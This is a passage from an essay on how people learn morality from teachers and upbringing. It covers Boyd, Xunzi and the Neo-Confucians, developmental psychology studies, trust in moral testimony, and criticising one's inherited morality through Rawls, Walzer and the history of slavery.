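The two methods may not be sharply distinct. Kenneth Boyd, in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, argues that a teacher's testimony can itself give a pupil understanding if the pupil contributes enough. He calls testimony *cooperative* when what the hearer already grasps plays a significant part in explaining and justifying what she comes to believe or understand.

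In Boyd's example, Sarah knows that hitting her sister is wrong because it hurts her, but she has never considered that her brother might suffer too. When she hits him to get a toy, her mother tells her that this is just as wrong as hitting her sister. Boyd thinks that Sarah now understands why she shouldn't hit her brother, and that this understanding comes from her mother's word. Sarah already grasped how her reasons support the rule about her sister, and her mother's claim lets her apply the same reasoning to her brother. Similarly, a man who thinks it wrong to eat intelligent animals can understand why he shouldn't eat the cuttlefish he has ordered as soon as his sister tells him how smart cuttlefish are.

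One could object that Sarah worked it out for herself and that her mother only prompted her, as a professor's hint can prompt a student to find a proof in logic. Boyd replies that the student has the proof, so she would keep her understanding even if she stopped trusting the professor. If Sarah stopped trusting her mother, he says, she would lose her belief about her brother, and her understanding with it.

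This reply creates a problem for Boyd. By Covaci's test, Sarah is deferring to her mother rather than understanding the rule if she would drop the belief as soon as she stopped trusting her. But if Sarah has connected the rule with her brother's tears, she no longer needs her mother's word. Her mother's remark seems to have worked as either propagation or transmission, depending on what Sarah did with it.

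Boyd has a stronger case when he denies that a person must reach moral understanding entirely on her own. Everyone relies on family and friends for some of it, and it would be absurd to set a threshold that someone who did 49 per cent of the thinking would just miss. His account also explains why the same remark can help one child understand but give another only a rule, depending on what each already understands. For example, Boyd accepts that Sarah's reasons for not hitting her brother are too remote to help her understand why she shouldn't lie to him. But a child can't get her first reasons by building on earlier ones, so Boyd's account needs something like Burnyeat's habits to explain how she gets them.

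### Xunzi on following a teacher

Ada learned the reasons for her habits within a couple of years of forming them. Confucian philosophers considered learners who might not grasp the reasons for decades, or ever. Xunzi, who lived in the third century BCE, thought such people should follow their teachers anyway.

Xunzi notoriously said that human nature is bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi*, he meant that people who simply follow their inborn desires end up fighting and robbing one another. He attributed what is good in people to "artifice", the habits they acquire by deliberate effort. The earlier Confucian Mencius had told learners to look inwards for the beginnings of virtue, but Xunzi directed them to the rituals of the ancient sage-kings, which covered everyday conduct as well as ceremonies. He compared these rituals to markers that warn travellers of dangerous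 places in a river.

Tiwald (2012), in *Xunzi on Moral Expertise*, finds two kinds of moral knowledge in Xunzi. A novice may know the rule that children should let their parents eat first, and recognise standard examples of it. An expert also knows what the rule requires in a particular case, such as whether it covers a snack, or how hard to press a father who says he isn't hungry. Xunzi said that a novice who prefers his own judgement to his teacher's is like a blind man telling colours apart. The novice might get a case right by luck, but he needs a teacher to know that he has.

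Xunzi's best argument for trusting the teacher is that the reasons for a ritual are hard to see without taking part in it. A learner has to practise it, watch how it affects people and find out how it fits with other rituals. At the village wine-drinking ceremony, for example, the guests toast one another in order of age. A person who takes part can gradually see that a community can honour its elders without excluding anybody. A beginner who refused to take part until they understood this might never understand it. In Burnyeat's reading of Aristotle, the learner similarly discovers that an act is fine by doing it.

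This is a good reason to follow a teacher for a while, but a bad teacher can also use it, by telling a doubtful pupil that she will understand after ten years' practice. Xunzi relied on history as a safeguard, because he believed there was ample evidence that the sage-kings' institutions had worked. Tang suggests that even a selfish person could recognise their benefits, such as peace and order. But this evidence is about a whole way of life, and it would hardly help a pupil in her second year to judge her own teacher.

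### Getting it oneself

More than a thousand years later, the brothers Cheng Hao and Cheng Yi and their successor Zhu Xi led a revival that scholars now call Neo-Confucianism. They emphasized *zide*, or "getting it oneself". Tiwald explains in *“Getting It Oneself” (Zide 自得) as an Alternative to Testimonial Knowledge* that a person gets something herself when her own good judgement, rather than the word of an expert or a tradition, makes it knowledge. Cheng Hao criticized Chan (Zen) Buddhists for having a master confirm their enlightenment. He thought that if they had really got it themselves, nobody else's opinion would affect them. Tiwald suggests that this criticism may be unfair, because a disciple could know something and still lack confidence that he knew it.

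On Tiwald's reading, the Neo-Confucians had three main objections to a life of deference. Two resemble Hills's point about moral worth and Howell's worry that borrowed beliefs don't fit with a person's feelings and desires. The third, which bears most directly on Xunzi, is that if beginners could trust none of their own judgements, they would have nothing from which good judgement could grow. The Neo-Confucians thought beginners can trust some of their judgements, such as a child's love for her parents, or the alarm people feel when they see a child about to fall into a well.

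Getting it oneself still involves a teacher. Confucius said that he held up one corner of a square and expected the student to come back with the other three. In an example from Mencius, a starving beggar refuses food that someone has trampled on because accepting it would be shameful, yet officials take bribes to pay for larger houses and see no shame in it. A teacher can put the two cases side by side, but the student has to feel the force of the comparison. Tiwald imagines a student called Isaac who sees no real similarity between the cases but condemns bribery because he guesses that he is supposed to. This doesn't count as getting it oneself, even though Isaac has drawn the right conclusion by himself.

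Zhu Xi and the Chengs expected students to read widely and work hard, and then let the conclusion come without forcing it. The historian Theodore de Bary took this as a sign of individualism. Tiwald thinks it was mainly a precaution against bias, since people in a hurry to reach a conclusion tend to reach one that suits them.

Zhu Xi also warned students not to skip steps. Someone who truly understands love for her family can go on to understand humane concern for people in general, and then care for animals, but she can't go straight from family to animals. Like Boyd's account, this explains why a true moral claim may mean little to someone who hears it too early. If Ada does not yet care much about strangers, she may not come to hold her teacher's verdict about meat as her own, and she might do better to start with strangers. Even then, Zhu Xi's steps would not settle how much care animals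 deserve, which is what the two teachers disagree about.

### Where learning ends

Xunzi and the Neo-Confucians disagree mainly about how much understanding most learners should aim for and how far a beginner may rely on herself. Tiwald points out that Xunzi also thought it better to understand one's practices, and that the Neo-Confucians also thought people should defer to experts and tradition in many areas of life.

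Xunzi thought only a sage fully understands the rituals. A dedicated scholar can hope to feel at ease in them and to judge well in the areas he has practised, while everyone else should treat them as established custom. Someone who sees a fault in a ritual may say so, but he may not change it on his own authority, because rituals, like languages, work only if people share them. Xunzi also believed that the sage-kings had already perfected them.

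For Zhu Xi and the Chengs, learning isn't complete until the learner knows for herself. Cheng Hao said that a person who only loves the Way, the right way to live, is like a visitor in someone else's garden, and that the Way becomes her own once she takes joy in it.

The custom of mourning a parent for three years shows the difference between Xunzi and Zhu Xi. Xunzi defended it because he thought deep pain needs a long time and a suitable form, and he would have told a pupil who saw no point in it to observe it anyway. In the *Analects*, a student tells Confucius that one year should be enough. When the student says he would feel comfortable with that, Confucius lets him do it, though he thinks the student callous. Zhu Xi's commentary suggests that Confucius cared less about making the student comply than about getting him to look within himself for reasons to mourn longer. Tiwald infers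 that Zhu Xi would sometimes let a beginner do wrong, if the harm were small, so that the beginner could come to see what was right.

That policy suits mourning better than hitting, where the beginner's mistakes hurt someone else. Xunzi's policy has a different weakness. Tiwald notes that Xunzi appears to assume that only men can become moral experts, and a pupil who practised the rituals all his life might become comfortable with that assumption too.

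Both sides also rely on guarantees that a learner today may not have. Xunzi's pupil can safely stop short of full understanding because the sages got the rituals right. Zhu Xi's pupil can trust what she gets for herself because, in his view, the objective patterns that make things right are also part of human nature. Tiwald doubts that people have the fully formed inborn capacity this seems to require. Dai Zhen, an eighteenth-century Confucian, also rejected the idea of such a capacity, but kept the ideal of getting it oneself. The Neo-Confucians were still not relativists, because they thought a student who got something herself had discovered what was right, and they criticised Buddhists for what they saw as subjectivism.

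### Signs that a standard is the learner's own

Cheng Hao expected someone who had got it herself to feel joy and confidence, but fanatics often feel both. A learner's abilities are better evidence that she holds a morality as her own. Boyd reports Philip Nickel's list of what a person who understands a moral claim can do. It is similar to Hills's list but also includes acting on the claim. An observer could look for four signs that Ada has internalised the lesson about sharing.

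If Ada can explain in her own words why sharing matters, she has probably learned more than a rule. But children can repeat explanations as easily as rules. Xunzi thought a student understood as well as his teacher when he gave the same explanation, but a student with a good memory could do that without understanding it. Someone who can't explain may still know what to do. Zhu Xi allowed that a person may know she must save the child at the well without knowing why.

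Success with *new cases* is harder to fake. Nobody had told Ada what to do about a girl standing alone in the playground. But one success doesn't prove much, because a learner can guess right, as Isaac did about bribery. An observer would need to see Ada handle several cases, including some where the rule and the reason behind it call for different actions. Xunzi held experts to a very high standard, saying that an archer who misses one shot in a hundred does not deserve to be called an expert.

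*Acting unwatched* shows that Ada isn't just avoiding a scolding, but not that she cares about her cousin. A child alone with her cousin may still be imagining what her mother would think. Locke advised parents to make children love praise and dread disgrace because these feelings would influence them "when you are not by", but he considered them only a stock onto which parents could later graft true morality. Aristotle distinguished virtuous people, who do right willingly, from self-controlled people, who have to overcome a contrary desire. Either kind of child would hand over the train, though the self-controlled one might sulk about it afterwards.

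The most telling sign is that the learner can correct the rule, as Ada did when she kept her inhaler. She might even correct her mother. If her mother told her not to play with the children of a family the neighbours dislike, Ada might answer that they will be sad if everyone leaves them out. She would be using her mother's own reason to object to the instruction, so she couldn't be merely doing as her mother says.

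A learner with a false standard could show all four signs. Suppose Ben's teacher taught him that animals exist for people to use, and suppose this view is false. At thirty, Ben might explain the view fluently, extend it to the force-feeding of geese, order steak when he eats alone, and tell his old teacher that her distaste for horse meat is inconsistent. If understanding requires truth, as Hills holds, Ben has not fully internalised his teacher's standard, but neither he nor anyone watching him could tell this from the four signs.

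## What do studies of children and students show?

Ada, who shared her trains, is invented, like most of the children in philosophers' arguments about moral learning, but psychologists have questioned and observed real children. Their studies give some idea of whether children think an act is right because a teacher says so, and of when children keep following a taught rule after the teacher leaves the room, though the studies can't show which teachers are right.

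### Could a teacher make it all right to hit?

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists believed that small children equate right and wrong with what adults command. Jean Piaget described an early *heteronomous* stage, in which a child regards morality as rules that others impose. *The Moral Development of the Child* mentions his finding that children at this stage expect the world itself to punish wrongdoers, and so think that a boy who steals apples and then falls through a rotten bridge got what he deserved. Lawrence Kohlberg thought that until about age six, children understand a wrong act as little more than an act that gets punished.

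Kohlberg's student Elliot Turiel doubted this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the test he and his colleagues used from the 1970s on. They told a child about a misdeed, such as pushing someone off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school. Then they asked whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, or if it happened at another school. By age four, most children said pushing would still be wrong but pyjamas would be fine wherever the school allowed them. They usually explained the first answer by the harm done and the second by rules and expectations. Psychologists call this the *moral/conventional distinction*.

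These answers are about what makes an act wrong, not how the child learned that it was. A girl's only reason for believing that hitting is wrong may be that her mother told her so, yet she may also believe that her mother couldn't make it right by changing her mind. She would then be treating her mother as an evidential authority. A child could therefore pass Turiel's test while deferring about nearly everything.

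### If God said you should steal

Turiel and his colleague Larry Nucci also put a question like the one in Plato's *Euthyphro* to children from religious homes. For *God's Word, Religious Rules, and Their Relation to Christian and Jewish Children's Concepts of Morality* (Nucci and Turiel, 1993), they interviewed 64 Amish-Mennonite children aged 10 to 16 about four moral rules and seven other religious rules. They asked whether religious authorities could change each rule, whether it applied to outsiders, and whether it depended on God's word. They also asked 64 Dutch Reform Calvinist children whether God's command could make a harmful act right, and then repeated the basic design with 64 Conservative and 32 Orthodox Jewish children.

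On the whole, the children thought moral rules applied to outsiders and would hold even if God had said nothing. They didn't think this about the other religious rules, though they believed religious authorities couldn't change some of those either. In a later dissertation, *The Role of Religion in the Domain Theory of Moral Development* (1997), most of 51 Orthodox Jewish adolescents gave similar answers about typical moral rules.

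Kunzman (2003), in *Religion, Ethics and the Implications for Moral Education*, argues that Nucci drew too much from the interviews. Over 90 per cent of the children said moral offences were wrong even for people whose religion had no rule against them. But only 40 per cent of the Mennonite children's justifications, and 75 per cent of the Jewish children's, were about harm or injustice. Sam, an 11-year-old Mennonite, kept saying that stealing was wrong because God had forbidden it, but thought it would still be wrong if God had never mentioned it. Kunzman points out that this doesn't show whether Sam would trust his own judgement over a command, because it only shows what he thinks when God is silent.

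The interviewers also asked about God's commands, and the answers were less clear. Cathy, who was ten, said stealing was wrong because it hurts people, but would be all right if God said so. When an interviewer asked 17-year-old Faith whether killing would be all right if God were a different kind of God, she answered, "That changes the whole thing. So, I don't know." Kunzman thinks her confusion is reasonable, because a God who commanded murder would not be the God she believes in. Adams says much the same about a God who commanded cruelty. The interviews are good evidence that most of these children don't think an act is wrong merely because God forbids it, but they reveal little about how far the children would defer to a God they believe is good.

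Reinecke and Solomon (2023), in *Children Deny that God Could Change Morality*, asked younger children a similar question. Their sample was 129 Americans aged 4 to 9. Each child heard about pairs of people who disagreed, such as about whether it is okay to stomp on someone's foot, and said which person was right. The experimenter then asked whether God could make the opposite true, and how sure the child was. Both the younger and older children in the study tended to deny that God could make foot-stomping okay.

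But the 4- to 6-year-olds gave much the same answer about physical facts, such as fire being hotter than snow. They may have found it hard to imagine that anything they were sure of could be different. Only the 7- to 9-year-olds treated plain moral rules as more fixed than both physical facts and disputed moral questions, such as whether one may steal food for a hungry person. The researchers didn't ask for reasons, so some children may also have meant that God never would make foot-stomping okay, rather than that God couldn't.

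Children in India gave a more complicated answer that is closer to the problem of Ada and Ben. For *Reasoning About the Scope of Religious Norms*, Srinivasan, Kaplan and Dahl (2018) studied 100 Hindu and Muslim children aged 9 to 15, who were growing up in Gujarat among neighbours with different religious teachers. In one story, a Muslim boy called Masood eats beef. According to Quartz's *Kids in India might be the future of religious tolerance*, most children said this was okay because he wasn't Hindu. UC Santa Cruz (2018) reported that the children preferred their own religion, but that the researchers found no evidence that they rejected the other religion's norms. The children did not extend this tolerance to hitting. Reinecke and Solomon say that both groups thought the moral rules applied to everyone, and that no parent, priest or god could change them.

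These children were something like relativists about beef, but not about hitting. If Ada's teacher had given her a rule for members of a religion, the children could have said that Ada and Ben were both right. But her teacher's verdict is presumably about what happens to the animals, which makes it more like the rule against hitting. The study shows that children can distinguish the two kinds of rule, but we can't use it to decide which kind a disputed rule is.

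### Permission and harm

Most studies in Turiel's tradition use misdeeds from the playground. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, tried more adult examples as well, in an online survey of 1,635 adults. Each participant read two versions of one story and said whether the act was OK in each. In six of the nine sets of stories, the versions differed in whether an authority had allowed the act or forbidden it. The percentages who called it OK were:

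| Act | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in training | 58 | 9 |
| Hitting | 52 | 14 |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44 | 5 |
| Whipping | 22 | 6 |
| Abusing prisoners | 15 | 1 |
| Pulling hair | 14 | 4 |

Many participants also thought it was OK for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor three hundred years ago, but not in 2004. Kelly and colleagues concluded that whether people judge a harmful act to be wrong sometimes depends on what authorities say or when the act takes place.

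The answers have other possible explanations. Some participants may have objected to a teacher spanking a pupil against her principal's orders partly because she was disobeying him and breaking the law. *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* suggests that participants may have excused the earlier officer because he acted in good faith, without thinking that whipping was ever right. The order in which participants read the two versions also affected their answers in all but three scenarios. Still, more than half of participants accepted the abuse of trainees once the army allowed it, and these explanations can't easily account for all of them. Permission probably counts for more when the authority seems to have a good reason for causing harm, such as preparing soldiers for capture. It made little difference to judgments of hair-pulling, which 86 per cent of participants rejected even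 when it was allowed.

*No Fair!* (Yucel, Brence and Vaish, 2026) casts doubt on the distinction in a different way. The researchers showed 62 American four-year-olds videos of misdeeds, then asked 30 of them whether each act they had called bad would be okay if the teacher said so. These children said no 70 per cent of the time for acts such as hitting, and 64 per cent of the time for acts such as wearing pyjamas to school. With so few children, the difference could easily be due to chance. If children this young also deny that a teacher can make wearing pyjamas okay, their answers about hitting may owe less to moral insight than to a habit of sticking to any rule they have learned.

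The children considered hitting and similar acts worse than breaking school conventions. But they thought taking more chalk than another child was about as bad as breaking a convention, even when both had done the same amount of work to fetch it. This doesn't refute Kornblith's suggestion that people have an inborn sense of fair shares, but four-year-olds don't seem to consider an unfair share much of a moral wrong.

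Children can also depend on authority in a less visible way, for their beliefs about what is harmful. Richard Shweder and his colleagues asked Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar about an eldest son who has his hair cut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. Those asked judged this a serious wrong, and by Shweder's test a moral one. Turiel and his colleagues replied that these people saw the meal as harmful because they believed it would keep the father's soul from salvation. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers the wider dispute about other cultures unsettled. But if Turiel's reply is right, someone may judge for herself that harm is wrong and still rely on others to learn which acts are harmful, since nobody can see a soul lose its salvation.

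*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* cites an experiment in which Joshua Rottman, Liane Young and Deborah Kelemen told seven-year-olds about odd but apparently harmless acts that the children had never heard of. Children who also heard an adult condemn the acts became more likely to call them wrong. This is the most direct evidence here that a child will accept a moral verdict on an adult's word, even when the child can see no harm in the act.

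### Willing obedience

A child may accept a rule and still not follow it. Grazyna Kochanska, a developmental psychologist, distinguishes two ways toddlers obey. In *committed compliance*, a child eagerly does what her mother asks and continues without reminders, as if it were her own plan. In *situational compliance*, she cooperates but stops when her mother stops prompting her.

In a 2001 study, Kochanska and her colleagues observed 108 children with their mothers at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. Mothers asked the children to do something tedious, such as tidying up toys, and told them not to touch some attractive toys within reach. The researchers later watched how the children behaved alone. Those who had shown more committed compliance were more likely to keep to their mothers' rules, but situational compliance didn't predict this. Children who look equally obedient in front of their mother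 can therefore behave differently when she is gone.

The link doesn't show that committed compliance causes children to behave well alone. A timid child may find it easier both to accept a prohibition and to keep to it, and the researchers found that more fearful children showed more committed compliance with prohibitions. The task also measures only whether children follow a rule unwatched, which is just one of the signs that a standard is their own. Touching a toy on a shelf is wrong only because the child's mother has forbidden it, so a child who eagerly accepts that rule might accept a worse one just as eagerly. The study is better evidence about how children come to adopt rules than about whether they understand them.

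### Explaining and threatening

Martin Hoffman, who studied empathy and moral development, thought that how parents discipline children affects what the children learn. He contrasted *power assertion*, which includes threats, force and taking away privileges, with *induction*, in which a parent points out how the child's act has affected someone else. When a mother tells her son, "He's crying because you took his train," she directs his attention to the other boy, and he may feel sorry for him. If she only threatens to send her son to his room, she directs his attention to himself.

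In 1967 Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein compared American seventh-graders' moral development with how their parents disciplined them. Among middle-class children, those whose mothers often used induction tended to score higher on measures such as guilt over wrongdoing, while those whose mothers relied on power assertion tended to score lower. The researchers found few such links among working-class children, so the pattern may not hold for all families. The study also doesn't show whether the discipline affected the children or the children affected the discipline, since parents may reason more with children who listen and shout at them less.

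Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued in 1994 that no method of discipline works equally well for every child and every misdeed. In their view, a child has to understand the parent's message accurately and then accept it. A long explanation can fail at the first step because the child loses track, and a raised voice can help by showing that the matter is serious. The child is more likely to accept the message if it seems fair and doesn't feel forced on her. This two-step account may explain why the findings about induction vary, but it is also harder to test, because almost any result could be attributed to a failure at one step or the other.

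Induction suits lessons whose point a child can observe. The boy can see for himself that his friend is crying. If his mother tells him that a son's haircut harms a dead father, she is also pointing out an effect on someone else, but he has to take her word for it. An explanation can therefore leave a child as dependent on the parent as a command would.

### From pressure to one's own values

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, puts motives for following a rule on a scale from outside pressure to full endorsement. Suppose Ada keeps refusing meat. Her motive could fall at any of these points:

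- *External regulation*: she expects her teacher to scold her if she eats it.
- *Introjected regulation*: nobody would scold her, but she would feel guilty or ashamed.
- *Identified regulation*: she considers it important not to make animals suffer.
- *Integrated regulation*: this concern also fits with the rest of what she values.

In 1989 Ryan and James Connell asked schoolchildren how far they agreed with various reasons for doing things such as homework or keeping a promise. Children's scores for neighbouring kinds of motive were more closely related than those for distant ones, as expected if the motives form a scale. Children who gave more identified reasons for treating others well also tended to show more empathy and have better relationships.

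These correlations support the ordering and suggest that endorsing a standard goes with other good things. They don't show that children move up the scale one step at a time, or that endorsement makes them kinder. A kind child may find it easier to say why kindness matters. The theory also seems to conflict with Vigani's view of shame. It places shame near outside pressure, whereas Vigani thinks shame helps a child care about what sort of person she is. Both could be right if shame is a useful stage that children need to move beyond.

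The scale doesn't measure whether a value is true, either. Ben's motive for ordering steak could be as fully integrated as Ada's motive for refusing it, whichever teacher is right.

### Students who discussed eating meat

Eric Schwitzgebel, whose surveys found that ethicists behave much like other professors, has also tested whether ethics classes change students. In 2020 he, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer reported an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some students read an article on the ethics of eating meat, and the others read one on charitable giving. Students could also watch a related video, and then they discussed their topic with a teaching assistant for 50 minutes.

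In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on what students said they ate. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. The researchers also gave students food vouchers, but too few students used them for any effect to show.

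A follow-up by the same three researchers had 730 students read and discuss James Rachels's "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism". Half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 per cent before the class to 54 per cent a few days after it, and the film made no detectable difference. According to receipts for 113 of the students, meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of their larger purchases, while its share stayed about the same among 226 students who had not had the class. This broadly replicates the first result, though the researchers did not assign students to the comparison group at random.

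Neither study followed the students for long. Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante followed students for three years after a different lesson, a 50-minute talk about meat, climate change and health. The students who heard it bought fewer meals with meat, and the effect showed no sign of fading. That suggests a single lesson can have lasting effects, but it is weaker evidence about moral teaching because the students mostly learned facts about the climate and their health.

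The experiments don't show that students can learn ethics by argument, without deferring to anyone. A student may have followed Rachels's argument and found it convincing, or she may have assumed that a published philosopher and her teaching assistant knew better than she did. Classmates who spoke up for vegetarianism may also have made her embarrassed to order a burger. The researchers said it was unclear which part of the teaching had worked. They could learn more by giving some students only the philosopher's conclusion and others the argument without his name, then testing whether either group could apply what it had learned to eggs or leather.

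The results don't show that the students improved, either. If Ben's teacher is right that eating meat is permissible, the class led some of them to a mistaken view. A good lecture defending meat-eating might have moved others the opposite way.

### Do adults distrust moral testimony?

McGrath's puzzle for moral realism starts from people's unease about accepting a moral view on someone else's word. Philosophers have mostly relied on their own reactions as evidence of this unease, but James Andow tested other people's. His *Why Don't We Trust Moral Testimony?* (2020) reports that participants were also more reluctant to rely on testimony about moral questions than about ordinary matters of fact.

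A survey like this can show that people other than philosophers share the unease. It is weaker evidence that morality is the cause, because moral questions also tend to be more controversial than questions such as where Tartu is. People may be just as wary of relying on one person about a disputed factual question, as Sliwa's example of the collector with the doubtful Monet illustrates. A fair comparison would need moral and factual questions on which people disagree equally, and speakers who seem equally well informed. A survey also can't show whether the unease is justified.

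People's distrust also depends on what the adviser recommends. In 2025 Simon Myers and Jim Everett reported that people trusted moral advisers, whether human or artificial, less when they recommended harming one person for the greater good. This fits McGrath's suspicion that people judge a moral adviser partly by whether they already agree with the advice. *Moral and religious convictions* claims that someone morally committed to the view that eating meat is wrong wouldn't care what authorities or the law said about it. That may be true of Ada and the law, but if she still believes it only on her teacher's word, her teacher is an authority whose change of mind would matter a great deal.

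What people say about moral advice may also be a poor guide to how they respond to it. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl gave 767 Americans a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. Before answering, each participant read a short piece of advice from ChatGPT for or against the sacrifice. Their judgements tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Because the advice included some argument, participants may have been partly persuaded rather than simply deferring. But about 80 per cent said they would have given the same answer without the advice, and even their guesses at what they would have said without it leaned towards the advice.

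## How can someone judge the morality they were raised in?

The people who took ChatGPT's advice about a moral dilemma mostly failed to notice how much it had swayed them. An upbringing lasts far longer than a chatbot's paragraph, so Ada may wonder whether she could ever notice what hers had done to her. She might reason like this:

1. All my moral standards came from the people who brought me up.
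2. I can judge their morality only by my own standards.
3. So when I criticise them, I am only hearing their voice again.

Even if the first two claims are true, the third doesn't follow, because the source of a standard doesn't determine what Ada can judge with it. A pupil who learned long division from her teacher can notice when the teacher makes a mistake. Teachers seldom work out everything that follows from their principles, and they don't always live by the parts they have worked out. When Ada was a child, her mother told her to avoid an unpopular family, and Ada objected with the same reason her mother had given for sharing.

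The comparison also suggests that learners should worry when they check a teacher's work by the same standard the teacher used. If the master built the shelf with a tape that is missing an inch, an apprentice who checks the shelf with the same tape won't find the error.

### When two lessons conflict

Suppose again that Ben's teacher taught him both that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small pleasure and that eating meat is permissible. He then visits a pig farm and comes to believe that buying bacon helps to cause such suffering. These three beliefs conflict, so he has to revise one of them.

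He could question what he saw, perhaps by checking whether the farm was typical. Or he could limit the principle to human suffering, but his teacher also taught him that it is wrong to kick a dog for fun, and he would have to give up that lesson too. If he extended the principle only to pets, he would need a reason for leaving out pigs other than his wish to keep eating pork. If he can't find one, he should probably reject his teacher's verdict about meat. He would have reached that conclusion using only her other lessons and a visit to a farm.

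A new case can have the same effect. A boy may learn both that parents decide how to bring up their children and that people must save a life when they easily can. He may not notice that the two lessons can conflict until a neighbour refuses a life-saving blood transfusion for her daughter.

John Rawls called the end point of this kind of adjustment *reflective equilibrium*. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he proposed that people start from their *considered judgements*, the ones they make when they are calm, know the facts and don't stand to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that fit these judgements, and when a principle and a judgement conflict, they may revise either. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, they also consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them, so they do more than make their existing beliefs consistent.

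This gives Ben some help in deciding which lesson to drop. His judgement that eating bacon is permissible is a poor candidate for a considered judgement because he enjoys bacon, whereas he gains nothing from thinking it wrong to kick dogs.

Richard Brandt objected that people who make their prejudices consistent may end up with consistent prejudices. This is true, and two careful people who start with different beliefs may also reach different conclusions. But everyone has to start with some beliefs. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea because they can never bring it into dry dock. They can replace any plank while they stand on the others. Ada's earlier plan to discard everything she had learned from others was like pulling up all the planks at once. Neurath's comparison gives less assurance that the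 repairs will be good. Sailors know that a plank is rotten when water comes in, but a moral mistake may harm only people or pigs whom those doing the repairs never hear.

### Critics who belong

In *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, Walzer (1985) says that most people who criticise their own societies use moral ideas those societies already have. He prefers the *connected critic*, such as Gandhi in India or Orwell in Britain, who argues with fellow members from principles they share. He thinks philosophers wrongly picture the critic as a detached outsider, like an imperial judge in a colony. Connected critics do need some distance from power, but Walzer thinks a little is enough.

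Walzer argues that a society's morality contains standards that critics can use against it, because people want to justify themselves to one another and must do so in terms that others can accept. Even self-interested rulers claim to serve everyone, and so they set standards that they will fail to meet. By "equality", the French revolutionaries mainly meant equality before the law and careers open to talent. But the word implied a broader promise, and later critics held capitalist societies to it. Walzer quotes the Italian novelist Ignazio Silone, who wrote that revolutionaries begin by "taking seriously the principles taught us by our own educators and teachers".

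John Locke's *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) shows that a critic may need to add little to the beliefs they were raised with. Religious persecutors said they were saving souls. Locke's fellow Protestants already believed that only sincere faith saves anyone. He pointed out that force can't make faith sincere, so by their own doctrine persecution couldn't save anyone.

Walzer admits that critics can be wrong. If workers think they already have enough equality, he allows that they may be mistaken about facts such as the size of income differences, but he doubts that they can be mistaken about what equality means in their own lives. A moral realist would disagree, since people can underrate what others owe them. But a realist can still accept Walzer's description of how critics argue.

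### The slaveholders' Bible

Many American slaveholders encouraged the people they enslaved to become Christians, and their preachers often preached on the verse in Ephesians that tells servants to obey their masters. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, remembered a master who whipped a lame young woman and quoted scripture to justify it.

The same Bible also contains the rule that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, applied this rule to their fellow Quakers, some of whom owned slaves. They observed that travellers at sea were terrified of being captured and sold into slavery in Turkey. Nobody in Pennsylvania wanted to be a slave, so by the rule they all professed, nobody there should keep one. The settlers added that the rule applied regardless of descent or colour. They thus used a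 principle they had been taught and a plain fact to condemn a practice that their community accepted. The Quaker meetings passed the protest along without acting on it, and the Quakers of Philadelphia did not forbid their members to own slaves until 1776. In his 1845 autobiography, Douglass likewise appealed to what he called the Christianity of Christ to attack the religion of the slaveholders.

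Slavery's defenders could also argue from within their own tradition. They pointed out that Abraham owned slaves and that Paul sent a runaway back to his master. They said the golden rule only requires a master to treat his slaves as he would reasonably wish to be treated if he were a slave. This makes their beliefs consistent, but only by assuming that some people may rightly be slaves, which was the point in dispute. The slaveholders' confidence on that point also fails Rawls's test, because they profited from slavery. Even so, testing their beliefs for consistency was not enough to refute them, and many defenders never changed their minds.

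### An upbringing without loose ends

In 1807 a London press printed a Bible for enslaved people in the British West Indies. The editors kept the instruction to obey one's master but left out the Israelites' escape from Egypt, presumably because they knew it might encourage readers to resist their enslavement.

A more thorough teacher could leave no such passages. Suppose Ben's teacher had taught him that only human suffering matters, and that kicking a dog is wrong only because it upsets the owner. Then what he saw at the pig farm would not conflict with any of her lessons. Criticism from within works by finding conflicts, so this is the most serious difficulty for it.

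Walzer suspects that whole societies this closed exist mainly in science fiction. He concedes that small, embattled religious communities come closer, and suggests that a critic of Amish or Hasidic life may have to appeal to Protestantism or Judaism more generally, or to American liberalism. Only a critic who has heard of these can appeal to them. In *Indoctrination, Moral Instruction, and Nonrational Beliefs*, Merry is more hopeful about religious traditions because many of them contain dissenting voices that a doubter can draw on. But he also notes that people in small villages must think carefully about what they may lose by holding an unusual belief.

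Sympathy can conflict with what someone has been taught, even when the lessons don't conflict with each other. Ben's teacher can tell him that a pig's suffering doesn't matter, but she can't easily stop it from bothering him. Jonathan Bennett's essay "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974) discusses Mark Twain's story of a boy who helps a slave called Jim to escape. Huck has been taught to see this as robbing Jim's owner, who has never done him any harm. He decides to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and concludes that he must be wicked. Huck's sympathy saves Jim but leaves the bad morality intact, because it never occurs to him that his feelings might be evidence against it. If he had treated "I can't do this to Jim" as a considered judgement, he would have had a reason to revise what he had been taught.

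Some evidence suggests that moral discomfort of this kind can lead people to leave a group. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, cites Romy Sauvayre's finding that cult members are more inclined to leave when the cult's values conflict with their own than when its doctrines seem implausible to them. Those who joined as adults brought values with them, though, so the finding may apply less to people born into a cult.

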